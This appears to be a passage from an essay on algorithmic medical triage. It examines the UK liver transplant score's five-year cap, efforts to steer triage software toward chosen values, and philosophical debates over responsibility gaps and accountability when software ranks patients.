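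As Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe, the developers built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The difference between the two forecasts is the Transplant Benefit Score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain that the forecasts cover only the next five years. If $S_1(t)$ is a patient's chance of being alive after $t$ years with the liver, and $S_0(t)$ the chance without it, the score is in effect

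$$\int_0^5 \left[S_1(t) - S_0(t)\right] dt.$$

A 30-year-old might live three more years without a liver transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old might live one more year without and 15 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 extra years and the older patient 14. If only the first five years count, the gains are two years and four, so the older patient gets the liver. Raising the limit to ten years would add five years to both gains, and the older patient would still come first. The younger patient moves ahead only when the limit passes 17 years. Real forecasts give probabilities of survival rather than fixed dates of death, so a ten-year limit would help younger patients somewhat, but the example suggests that a small extension might help them less than they hope.

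Attia and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled the score using a Scottish transplant unit's records. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on standard measures than patients aged 25 to 49, but their median score was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the gap came from the forecasts of survival without a transplant, which had a median of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The median forecasts with a transplant were similar, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger.

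So a score that NHSBT introduced to gain life-years has mostly ranked patients by how soon they would die without a liver, which is close to treating the worst off first. Narayanan and colleagues trace this to the cap as well. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so forecast survival with a transplant is around 4.5 years for most groups and barely affects the ranking. Treating the worst off first is a respectable principle, but NHSBT had announced a different one. Older patients may in fact die sooner without a transplant, although Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data might have distorted those forecasts.

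The developers chose five years because they had the data. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would undervalue transplants for younger people. In 2023 a liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT disputes a similar claim about people under 40, pointing out that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years. This shows that younger patients could reach the top of the list, but not whether more would have done so under a longer horizon.

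NHSBT has made two changes to the score for other reasons, neither of which removed the five-year cap. The original version predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, so patients with liver cancer rarely received offers. NHSBT updated the estimates in October 2022, after a simulation that, it reported, ranked more of these patients first. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

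In the same review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% in the periods since. Narayanan and colleagues accept the finding of follow-up studies that the scheme saves more lives than the old system, but suspect that some of the benefit came from sharing livers nationally.

A larger revision is under way. In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked in a joint response for more weight on life-years beyond the five-year cap and for a score that includes quality of life (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommendations that followed would base priority on need, including quality of life, stop using age as an unadjusted variable, and give patients an appeals process. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced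 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote Attia's critique of the score, would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford.

### Can clinicians weigh values better case by case?

The liver score applied one ranking of aims to everyone on the list. In 2019, Rosalind McDougall made a related objection to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. If a system ranks treatments by how long patients are likely to live, its design assumes that a longer life matters most. A patient who would give up some months to avoid severe side effects then gets a recommendation based on someone else's values. McDougall called for "value-flexible" systems that adapt to each patient's aims, not for doctors to do without such systems.

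That remedy suits decisions about a patient's own care better than decisions about scarce resources. Someone with a bleeding stomach may reasonably accept a 3% risk to go home to a husband with dementia, and a physician or a flexible system could lower the pressure to admit her. But when patients compete for the same resource, a patient's values can't determine how much their claim counts against other people's. If Elsa, Farid and Grace could each choose the principle for allocating the ventilator, each could pick the one that puts them first.

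A patient's suffering can affect what they need, but a forecast of survival in days leaves out most of it. One patient in the April 2025 response waited two years for a liver, with itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Another had planned suicide if life on the waiting list got any worse. A doctor who has seen the patient every month knows about this suffering.

UK transplant centres can sometimes act on such knowledge, because they choose the recipients of livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. These livers accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first 90 months. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood), calls this discretion "a lifeline for some PSC patients" and wants centres to keep it until a new national scheme has proved fair. This is probably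 the best evidence in the UK case for leaving some value judgements to clinicians, but the charity represents the patients who benefit, and there are no figures on who lost out.

A related argument came out of a roundtable at Oxford in May 2025. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma argue against assuming that when a doctor and an algorithm disagree, the one with better knowledge should prevail. They describe a 68-year-old patient whose doctor suspects a stomach problem and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's software flags a high chance of a cardiac event and recommends admission. They note that medical decisions also involve values and competing views of risk, so greater accuracy may not settle who is right.

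A doctor and triage software can agree on a patient's risk and still recommend different things. Suppose both put the risk of a heart problem at 4%. The software recommends admission because its threshold is 3%, while the doctor recommends discharge because someone with a 30% risk needs the last bed. If they disagreed about whether the patient had a heart problem, the better predictor should prevail, but more accurate predictions wouldn't settle this disagreement. The software could take bed numbers into account, but someone would have to decide how much they should matter.

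### Written rules and bedside values

Clinicians who decide case by case also rank aims, and usually nobody can inspect the ranking. Segal describes two patients who need the same scanner, one with a suspected stroke and the other with possible bleeding in the brain after a car crash. The rule is to scan the more urgent case first, but it doesn't define urgency for these two. One doctor might choose the patient with more brain function to lose, and another might choose the patient more likely to die. They would be applying different principles, perhaps without noticing.

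Segal also thinks doctors are badly placed to be impartial, because each owes the best possible care to their own patient. Two doctors competing for one bed may both exaggerate how ill their patients are. An algorithm has no such duty to an individual patient. People can also read a written rule and argue about it before it affects them.

The liver score supports much of this reply. Because it was a formula, the surgeon Ewen Harrison and colleagues could turn it into a web calculator. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, used it and found out how her age affected her chances. Attia and colleagues could also run the score on about 1,800 patients' records, which nobody could have done with a consultant's private judgement.

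Although the rule was written down, it was not transparent. Meredith learned of the score by accident, and her own liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it. When she asked to have it explained, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She also found that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal. According to PSC Support, some changes that advisers had agreed were not made for more than five years. A clinician who recognises a mistake, by contrast, can act differently with the next patient.

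Public debate can be slow too. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes how the US transplant network began rewriting its kidney algorithm in 2003 and held several public debates. Early versions focused on gaining the most life-years, and a 2008 proposal would have consistently favoured younger recipients. Participants also brought up equity between races and age groups. Narayanan and colleagues note that the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

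Public pressure can change a rule faster than that. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports NHSBT's announcement on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors. The old rule had placed children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older, and doctors and families had complained that children waited five times as long. The new rule takes effect nationwide within a week. Adults who now wait longer also have a grievance, but everyone can see the rule that caused the longer wait.

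Narayanan and colleagues also worry that automation favours factors that are easy to calculate, such as years of survival. Many people think it matters whether patients contributed to their own illness, but few committees would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking alcohol. In their view, the public ends up with a utilitarian system, one that aims for the greatest total benefit, without ever having chosen it.

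The liver scheme shows that a rule can include other aims. When an eligible liver reaches the main stage of the process, it has a 10% chance of going to a separate pathway, which includes patients whose main problem is a symptom such as intractable itching. That share is a value judgement about how much suffering should count beside the risk of death. Because the designers wrote it into the rule, it can be checked in the ninety-month review, where the actual share was 491 of 4,910 livers.

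A low quality-of-life score could raise a patient's priority at one hospital and lower it at another, depending on the principle each hospital applies. The charities want a poor quality of life on the waiting list to raise a patient's priority, because it shows greater need. Some health systems instead multiply the years a treatment would add by the quality of those years, which gives less priority to a disabled patient whose score would still be low after treatment.

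### Steering a system towards chosen values

Some researchers have tried to make triage software follow whichever values its users select. In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, such as battlefield triage. Its researchers therefore measure how closely an algorithm's choices match the values of a chosen decision-maker.

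*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which the programme supported, tested language models on 200 triage scenarios. Its scenarios expand and correct an earlier set of 62 by Hu and colleagues, which covers six attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and willingness to follow protocol. Each attribute has a high and a low setting. High fairness means considering only medical need, while low fairness allows a medic to favour members of the same unit or people of high status.

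In DecisionFlow, a language model lists the possible actions and the facts relevant to each, such as the severity of an injury. It then weights those facts according to the value the user has chosen and drops any with a weight below 0.3. The system totals the remaining figures for each action, picks the action with the highest total and explains the choice.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With no instruction, each choice counts as either high or low, so the high and low percentages add up to 100%.

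| Method | Matches the high setting | Matches the low setting |
|---|---|---|
| No value specified | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Value specified | 88.0% | 22.0% |
| Value specified, majority of three answers | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% |

Simply telling the model to use the low setting changed little, and it still made the matching choice in only 22% of scenarios. DecisionFlow raised this to 68%, but still failed to follow the specified value in almost a third of cases. Newer models would probably do better. The worked steps also make errors easier to find. In one case the system gave two strategies totals of 1.26 and 1.17, then chose the one with the lower total. In another it left out the fact that a patient was already prepared for surgery, which mattered most for continuity of care.

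These tests measure how well a model follows a stated preference. The researchers named the value, defined it and decided in advance which option expressed it. Even their definition of fairness is a value judgement, since a supporter of lotteries would deny that fairness means putting medical need first.

A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* has a similar limit. It used several language-model agents to simulate a committee that selects patients for liver transplants. According to UHN Research's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, the agents accurately identified which patients were likely to benefit. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* suggests that AI could make such decisions more consistent and transparent. But judging the agents by that accuracy assumes that likely benefit should decide who joins the waitlist.

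Judgement would include noticing that a rule fails in a particular case. The low setting for following protocol comes closest to this, because the model is instructed to make an exception when a rule was not meant for the situation or would lead to a worse result. The model needs some grasp of the rule's purpose to do that, but it has still been told to look for exceptions. A harder test would use an ordinary protocol without that instruction and include a few patients for whom following the protocol would defeat its purpose. Researchers could then alter details that should or shouldn't matter and see whether the model's choices changed accordingly. If a model passed as often as experienced clinicians, it would be hard to insist that it was only following a preference.

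In many triage decisions, a hospital wants its staff to follow a stated preference. A nurse who applies a ventilator protocol isn't supposed to decide afresh for each patient how to weigh lives against life-years. The value judgements in triage therefore give people a strong reason to write and revise the rules themselves, but a much weaker reason to have a clinician apply them every time. Exceptions need some human judgement, but software could find patients like the one who couldn't sleep for itching, perhaps more reliably than a busy clinic, and refer them to a panel that can change their priority.

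## Does accountability require a human decision-maker?

Even a hospital that chooses its triage rules with care and has software apply them will sometimes lose a patient because the software got it wrong. When a nurse makes that mistake, the family knows whom to ask about it. Many people see this as a reason to keep a person in charge, and their argument has four steps:

1. When a triage decision costs a patient's life, someone should answer for it.
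2. Software can't answer for anything.
3. The people who designed, bought or used the software may have had too little knowledge or control to answer for what it decided about this patient.
4. So if software makes the decisions, there will be deaths for which nobody can answer.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm, such as a patient's death in triage, for which it isn't fitting to hold any person responsible because a machine made the decision. This is a reason to keep a human decision-maker only if the gap is bad and a human would close it, and philosophers disagree about both points.

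### From lung biopsies to killer robots

The idea that learning machines create a gap in responsibility dates from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). On the usual view, people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the operating instructions determine who has control. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold, because the machine changes its own rules and neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do.

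One of Matthias's examples is a system that learns to find cancer cells in lung biopsies, for clinics without an experienced pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to prevent false alarms. A false diagnosis may cause a healthy person great suffering, but the developers chose the safer trade-off and the system's limits were known. The clinics that use it also have no expert who could check each result.

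How well this applies to triage depends on the software. The Glasgow-Blatchford score never changes and anyone can add it up, so a physician who relies on it knows exactly how a patient will be scored. A neural network could create a responsibility gap even if it stopped learning before the hospital bought it, because nobody can read its rules. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* notes that some later authors trace these gaps to opacity or complexity as well as to learning.

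Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow considers holding the designers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and finds none of these satisfactory. The more the machine makes its own choices, the less those choices can be attributed to the people who built or deployed it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, arguing that accepting responsibility for a death is "a minimal expression of respect" and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted.

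Sparrow argues that a weapon is acceptable only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, no matter how many lives it would save. That requirement is hard to defend in a hospital, even though a hospital surely owes its patients as much as a country owes its enemies. A weapon kills people who would otherwise have lived, whereas triage software, like a nurse, fails to save people who were already in danger. Suppose the nurses' mistakes at one hospital caused ten deaths a year and software's mistakes would cause seven. Keeping the nurses so that somebody could answer for every death would mean three more deaths a year. Patients who don't know whether they will be among those three have good reason to prefer the software.

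### One wrongly ranked patient

Iris, who is 58, arrives at an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. Triage software, with no human review, assigns her to level 4, a low priority. She is having a heart attack, and two hours later she dies in the waiting room. The software had triaged patients more accurately than the department's nurses in a fair trial, although most of those nurses would have recognised her heart attack. Her husband asks who is responsible.

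The answer depends on what he means by accountability. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that separates five possible responsibility gaps. The table applies them to Iris.

| Gap | What would be missing |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to give a public account of her death |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves moral blame for it |
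| Compensation | Someone to pay her family |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent deaths like hers |
| Virtue | Anyone inclined to take responsibility for what the software does |

Some of these gaps are much easier to fill than others. The hospital can pay compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame. It can make a named doctor responsible in advance for reviewing every missed emergency. Its medical director can tell Iris's husband how the hospital tested the software and why it chose to rely on it. But if the software is opaque, the director may not be able to explain why it ranked Iris so low.

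Blame is different, because there may be nobody who deserves it. But the same is true when a nurse carefully follows the protocol and still misses an unusual heart attack, and we don't usually think that makes it wrong to employ nurses. The virtue gap is probably the most worrying in the long run. No job description can make people care about a mistake, and staff who get used to saying that the computer decided may stop asking whether the decision was good.

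### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, people are responsible for the harms we can trace to them, and when we can't trace a harm to anyone, it is misplaced to demand that someone be held responsible, much as it would be after a lightning strike. Pet owners answer for the damage their animals do even though they don't control everything the animals do, an example that Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, take from this debate. *Find the Gap* (2024) also points out that people routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control. If that removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

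Tigard's argument won't satisfy Iris's husband if it amounts to saying that he shouldn't have asked. Unlike the lightning, the software was chosen by somebody at the hospital, so the more promising reply is to trace her death to people. Tigard suggests directing criticism and other measures at designers, programmers or users. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) asks how such measures could track the harm that a neural network causes. A developer might have tested the network thoroughly and still been unable to foresee this error.

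*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a case that challenges both sides. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI with a better record classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

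People who deny that there is a responsibility gap can say that the radiologist met the standard of care. On this view, medicine could accept an AI that is right 97.5% of the time, just as factories accept a small share of defective goods. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes the standard is good enough, which is what it needs to prove. The deniers can also say that the radiologist is responsible because he chose to defer. Lang and colleagues find it strange to put all the responsibility on him merely because the AI can't bear any, especially when many other people contributed to the outcome.

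This example is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a human decision-maker for the sake of accountability, because the radiologist already was one and could have ordered the biopsy. If there is a responsibility gap here, the hospital can't close it just by giving a person the final say. It would also have to stop its doctors from deferring to better predictors, and then more patients would get the wrong diagnosis.

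### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Lang and colleagues accept that there are gaps in responsibility and propose that people fill them voluntarily, with each task going to whoever is best placed to do it. Developers would anticipate where the AI will fail and prevent errors from recurring. Hospitals and their staff would explain its output to patients and account for any harm. Anyone who introduces an opaque system knows that it will sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee, and accepts that risk on patients' behalf.

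Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of forced supererogation to explain why people should answer for something that wasn't their fault. Ordinarily, someone can choose a merely acceptable option instead of a heroic one. In Cohen's cases there is no acceptable middle option, so taking responsibility is especially praiseworthy and refusing is wrong, though not blameworthy. This combination, though it sounds odd, fits what many people would think of a hospital that correctly told Iris's husband that nobody was to blame and then ended the meeting.

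One worry is that apologies invite lawsuits. Lang and colleagues answer that if the AI reduces errors overall, clinicians should face fewer claims than before. Another worry is that the radiologist suffers for deferring, even though it was the right thing to do. They admit this is harsh but think sharing the burden makes it bearable. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, offer a simpler arrangement for military robots, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and a hospital could ask the same of its medical director.

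Volunteering to take the blame probably doesn't make anyone blameworthy. A director who says "it was my fault" when it wasn't is telling Iris's husband something false, even if the motive is kind. But a director can sincerely take on the duties to explain, apologise and put things right. These duties are part of answerability, which means being the person others can ask for the reasons for a decision and who will stand by those reasons. Lang and colleagues themselves treat answerability as the central virtue here.

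Bleher and Braun compare the danger of sharing responsibility to the bystander effect, in which nobody helps because everyone assumes that someone else will. They think responsibility gaps arise when institutions manage shared responsibility badly, and that hospitals have long had to manage it. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for a department, while the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment. After a bad outcome, the patient's doctor, the medical director, the hospital or all three may be liable, depending on their contracts. Adding a software company complicates this arrangement but doesn't fundamentally change it.

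Negligence law could still leave Iris's family with nothing. The Bolam test, which Giubilini (2025) mentions in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, is whether a doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. If responsible doctors accept the triage software, relying on it may not be negligent. No-fault compensation avoids this problem because the family has to show only that the error caused the harm. New Zealand already covers treatment injuries without proof of fault. Matthias observes that societies spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and Danaher suggests social insurance funds for harms from automated decisions. Such a fund would compensate the family, but paying them wouldn't explain what went wrong. If the fund pays for every error, the hospital also has less financial reason to prevent the next one, so somebody still needs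 a duty to investigate.

### What do clinicians owe their patients?

Giubilini uses the debate to ask what clinicians owed their patients before there was any AI. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should still apologise to the family and explain what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes no such explanation. The difference, which Giubilini takes from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, is that the driver had an obligation to avoid hitting people, while the person opening the door had no obligation to guard against breaking vases. On this view, people must answer for a harm they caused if they had an obligation to prevent it, whether or not they are to blame.

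Doctors are obliged to prevent harm to their patients, so a doctor who relies on an AI must answer for any harm that results. The doctor may have a good answer if the AI was more reliable than the doctor and relying on it was in the patient's interest. People who deny that there is a responsibility gap are therefore committed to the view that clinicians must answer for harm even when they are not to blame for it.

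People who think there is an accountability gap need to explain what a doctor's duty requires beyond using the most reliable method available. Giubilini suggests that it might require a minimum standard of accuracy, or more time and resources for each diagnosis. Those would be duties of the health system as much as of the doctor, and they would apply to human triage too.

Giubilini discusses cases in which a person makes the final decision, but thinks the points probably carry over to a health system that lets an AI decide. If they do, Iris's hospital must answer for her death, so the third step of the accountability argument fails for answerability even if it succeeds for blame. The hospital needs somebody who will answer for its decisions, but that person doesn't have to be at the triage desk.

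The quality of the answer still matters. A hospital can justify using a model by saying that it makes fewer mistakes than the nurses, but Iris's husband also wants to know why his wife had to wait. A nurse could say that Iris looked well and had a normal pulse. A hospital with a readable score could list the points that made up hers, but one with an opaque model may be unable to say anything about her case. This is a reason to prefer readable software, and it favours a nurse over opaque software only to the extent that the nurse's stated reasons are the real ones.

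### Whose judgement does the decision express?

Giving a nurse the final say may not make the decision the nurse's own. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who has to fill one job. If Susan reads every application herself, her choice reflects what she values, such as a good work ethic but not overwork. If she follows a program's recommendation without knowing how it weighs experience against education, the choice partly reflects someone else's values. Susan then loses what Zeiser calls decision ownership, which is distinct from answerability and from accountability, which is about whom to blame.

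According to Zeiser, there is a gap in ownership when a tool relies on values that significantly affect the outcome and that the user hasn't endorsed, even if the user happens to share them. Suppose triage software recommends level 2 for anyone whose risk of critical illness is above 5%, which treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A nurse who would consider a missed case 50 times as bad accepts the software's recommendation of level 3 for a patient with a risk of 4%. Although the forecast is correct, the patient is waiting because of a ratio that the nurse never saw and would have rejected.

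Zeiser considers three remedies. The software could show the value judgments built into it so that the nurse can endorse or reject them, let the nurse adjust them, or give only a forecast, such as a 4% risk, and leave the rest to the nurse. But even a forecast reflects its developers' choices, as the liver score did. It is harder still for a nurse to take responsibility for the value judgments in a system that learns from clinicians' past decisions. If triage software imitated the levels that thousands of nurses had assigned, it would reflect some average of their values, and nobody could say what ratio it used.

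A defender of automation can reply that nurses already apply other people's values whenever they follow a triage protocol. A decision that follows a hospital's rule can belong to the people who chose the rule, if they understood it. On this account, if the hospital accepted the vendor's default threshold without asking what it implied, the decision isn't the hospital's, and putting a nurse at the desk wouldn't change that. Zeiser doesn't claim that every such gap is harmful. How much a gap matters depends on how important individual judgement is to the decision, and it is often not very important when nurses apply a triage protocol.

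### The case against full automation

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, think doctors should take part in every medical decision. They begin with the argument's second step, that a machine can't be responsible. In their view, holding someone responsible is useful because it influences their behaviour, and this works only if the agent can recognise an act as its own. They argue that AI systems lack the self-awareness to do so. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) disputes the wider assumption that machines can't deserve blame. But blaming the triage software would do little for Iris's husband, who wants an answer from someone who understands what he has lost.

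Verdicchio and Perin then assess four arguments against full automation and reject two. To the argument that software trained on fallible human data can't be reliable enough, they reply that some systems already seem more accurate than professionals. To the argument that medicine is partly an art and needs creativity, they reply that AlphaGo, a program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, found a move that no expert expected.

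Two other arguments for keeping human decision-makers concern security and transparency. On security, attackers can reverse a system's diagnosis by altering a few pixels of a medical image, a change no human viewer would notice. This is a serious risk, but a doctor looking at the same image would miss the change too. A doctor who also examines the patient might notice that the result makes no sense, so the security argument supports having a doctor examine the patient at least as much as having a doctor make the decision.

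Verdicchio and Perin argue that patients have a right to an explanation, which a doctor can't give without understanding how the system reached its result. One objection is that medicine already uses many treatments that nobody fully understands. They answer that a doctor can at least tell a patient what the evidence is and what its limits are, whereas an opaque system replaces the doctor's reasoning and gives the doctor no explanation to pass on. If they are right, a hospital shouldn't let an opaque model decide. But a fully automated Glasgow-Blatchford score would give every patient a complete explanation, so the argument only counts against opaque systems.

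Verdicchio and Perin also propose applying the principle of confidence to doctors who work with AI. A surgeon may assume that the rest of the team is doing its job unless there are clear signs to the contrary. Similarly, a doctor could rely on a diagnostic system unless, for example, someone was using it outside its approved purpose or there were concrete reasons to doubt it. This is fairer than holding doctors responsible for every error, but the doctor isn't liable when the system makes a mistake without any warning sign, as it did with Iris. Even the arrangement they favour therefore leaves many errors without anyone to blame. They acknowledge the further difficulty that a doctor has to check the system's work to notice that something is wrong.

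Blaming either the clinician or the developer is too simple. For one system that detects brain malformations, Verdicchio and Perin count at least six parties involved, including the company that supplied the scanner, the hospitals that contributed to a reference atlas of brains and the researchers who chose the geometric model. The gastroenterology review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* holds that ultimate responsibility should stay with healthcare professionals and their institutions however the technology develops. Holding institutions responsible seems reasonable, but holding individual clinicians responsible could mean blaming them for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

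### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good and are a benefit of automation, whereas most people in this debate assume that such gaps are at best tolerable. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a real moral claim unmet. Danaher considers triage perhaps the clearest example.

A physician who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, may choose correctly and still feel that the other patient had a claim. Danaher explains this by following the philosopher Bernard Williams in comparing two kinds of conflict. If you believe that you married on a Friday and a calendar shows that it was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. But if you want both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, you can choose Aruba and still wish for New York. Moral conflicts are like conflicts between wishes. Some philosophers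 deny that the physician faces a dilemma, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others say that the duty to save one patient outweighs the duty to save the other, for instance because one of them would gain more years of good health. Danaher finds neither view convincing as an account of how such choices feel.

Danaher, drawing on Lisa Tessman, gives two deeper reasons: there are many values with no common scale, and each person is unique, so saving one doesn't cancel what we owe another. Readers who reject these claims can still accept much of the argument, because uncertainty about them is enough to make the choice a burden.

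People cope with that burden in three ways:

- **Illusion.** The physician decides that the choice was obvious. This prevents paralysis and distress, but it means avoiding the truth, and it may break down when the same choice keeps coming back.
- **Delegation.** The physician hands the choice to someone else. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can let an arbitrator decide, which also keeps the peace between them. But the burden then falls on the arbitrator, and people who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions.
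- **Taking responsibility.** The physician makes the choice and lives with it. This develops character and faces the facts, but it exposes the physician to guilt, and to blame from people who would have chosen differently.

Danaher uses social media to illustrate the harm that delegation can do. Companies employ people to review disturbing posts so that the rest of us don't have to see them, and many moderators report that the work is stressful or traumatic. Software can make a tragic choice without suffering, but we get the full benefit only if we stop looking for someone to hold responsible afterwards. Danaher thinks much of the benefit comes earlier, when clinicians can tell themselves the choice isn't theirs to make.

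Danaher's argument covers only tragic choices. A hospital should delegate these only if it is confident that the system is reliable and deals with the moral trade-offs involved. Delegating still has drawbacks, particularly if people get out of practice at moral judgement. The argument also wouldn't apply to machines that could suffer from making such choices, though he thinks present machines can't.

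The first caveat excludes Iris's case, because her death resulted from a mistaken forecast and the right answer was to see her immediately. The argument applies to Elsa, Farid and Grace, who all needed the same ventilator and whose forecasts were correct. So Danaher's argument doesn't excuse hospitals' errors, and most triage desk decisions aren't tragic in this sense, because nearly everyone will see a doctor eventually.

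### Four objections to Danaher

Critics could say that a lottery would do the same job without a sophisticated machine. Sailors on a sinking raft can draw lots so that nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes right and adds that computers are good at running large ones. But when claims aren't equal, we usually want them weighed, as when a health service divides money between hospitals. A lottery between Elsa, Farid and Grace would save fewer lives than always choosing Elsa, so a hospital that cares about that difference can't use one.

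Lotteries are a problem for Sparrow's objection to landmines, which is partly that nobody decides which civilians they will kill. Nobody decides who gets the ventilator in a fair lottery either, yet the lottery doesn't seem to treat anyone with contempt, probably because somebody chose it and can defend it to those who lose. An algorithm could avoid treating patients with contempt in the same way, if somebody chose it and can defend it to those who lose out.

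Ezio Di Nucci objects more directly that people don't lose any responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers divided their budget themselves and something went wrong, they would be responsible, and it is hard to see why letting software divide it should change that. Lang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which clinicians who use software to run a weighted lottery are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board.

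Danaher accepts that people can be responsible for the decision to delegate, but gives three reasons to think that some responsibility disappears. Choosing an arbitrator can be blameless even if the arbitrator's ruling is open to criticism. People who appreciate how tragic these choices are should be slow to blame anyone for delegating them. Finally, perhaps nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

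That last reason supports more than Danaher needs, because if nobody deserves blame for choosing between Elsa and Farid, neither does a doctor who makes the choice personally. The remedy would then be to stop blaming doctors, and the software would be useful mainly because people find it hard to stop. Danaher more or less says so, hoping that machines might disrupt the habit of blaming them. The comparison with an arbitrator is also of limited help, since an arbitrator is a person who can give reasons for the ruling.

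Another objection is that organisations will use machines to hide their responsibility, which philosophers call agency laundering. Danaher discusses Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. The response is that there is nothing to launder if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, and that organisations should have to show openly that the choice is tragic before they delegate it. But a hospital could meet that test and still hide its responsibility for the shortage that forced the choice. It may be nobody's fault that Elsa, Farid and Grace can't share a ventilator, but the lack of a second one may result from careless planning. Using software to choose between the three shouldn't shield whoever decided how many ventilators to buy from blame.

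The remaining objection is that automation makes tragic choices harder to ignore. Debates about criminal risk scores have shown that a score usually can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Programmers have to write down which definition they are sacrificing, while human judges can leave it vague. Danaher concedes that this can happen, but replies that explanations aren't always good and that developers could deliberately build systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing values.

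This is the weakest part of the case. If nobody can see how a system makes moral trade-offs, a hospital can't easily satisfy Danaher's own second caveat, that the system should deal with them properly. If the UK liver score had been deliberately opaque, the people who ran it might have felt better, but younger patients would have found it much harder to show what was happening to them.

Danaher's argument is more persuasive in a narrower form. A hospital can accept that nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice and still require someone to explain the rule, pay compensation for errors and listen to complaints. This would spare clinicians guilt and scapegoating while still giving Farid's family someone to ask.

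### Triage officers and committees

Hospitals found a way to relieve bedside clinicians of tragic choices without using software. Besides setting out a points system, the Pittsburgh policy on ventilators moved the decision from the treating doctors to a triage officer, an experienced critical care doctor who led a small team. This was meant to make decisions more objective, spare doctors a conflict between their own patient and everyone else's, and reduce moral distress. Similarly, under New York's guidelines, the treating doctor supplied the clinical facts and an officer or committee decided.

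Assigning these choices to a triage officer or committee is delegation in Danaher's sense, and it preserves most of what defenders of accountability want. A triage officer can explain a decision, and a family who suspects a mistake can appeal to a person. The burden that worries Danaher remains, however, and can fall on fewer people. If ten doctors would each have faced two of these choices in a week, one officer now faces 20. The work may be easier for an officer who has never met the patients, and committee members can share the decisions or take turns. But the experience of content moderators suggests that concentrating distressing work in a few people can harm them.

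A triage officer who follows the Pittsburgh point system has little discretion, and software would rank most patients in the same order. A hospital could therefore let the software rank patients and have the committee approve the rule, hear appeals and talk to families. Someone would still be accountable to patients for each decision, even though no person had chosen between them.

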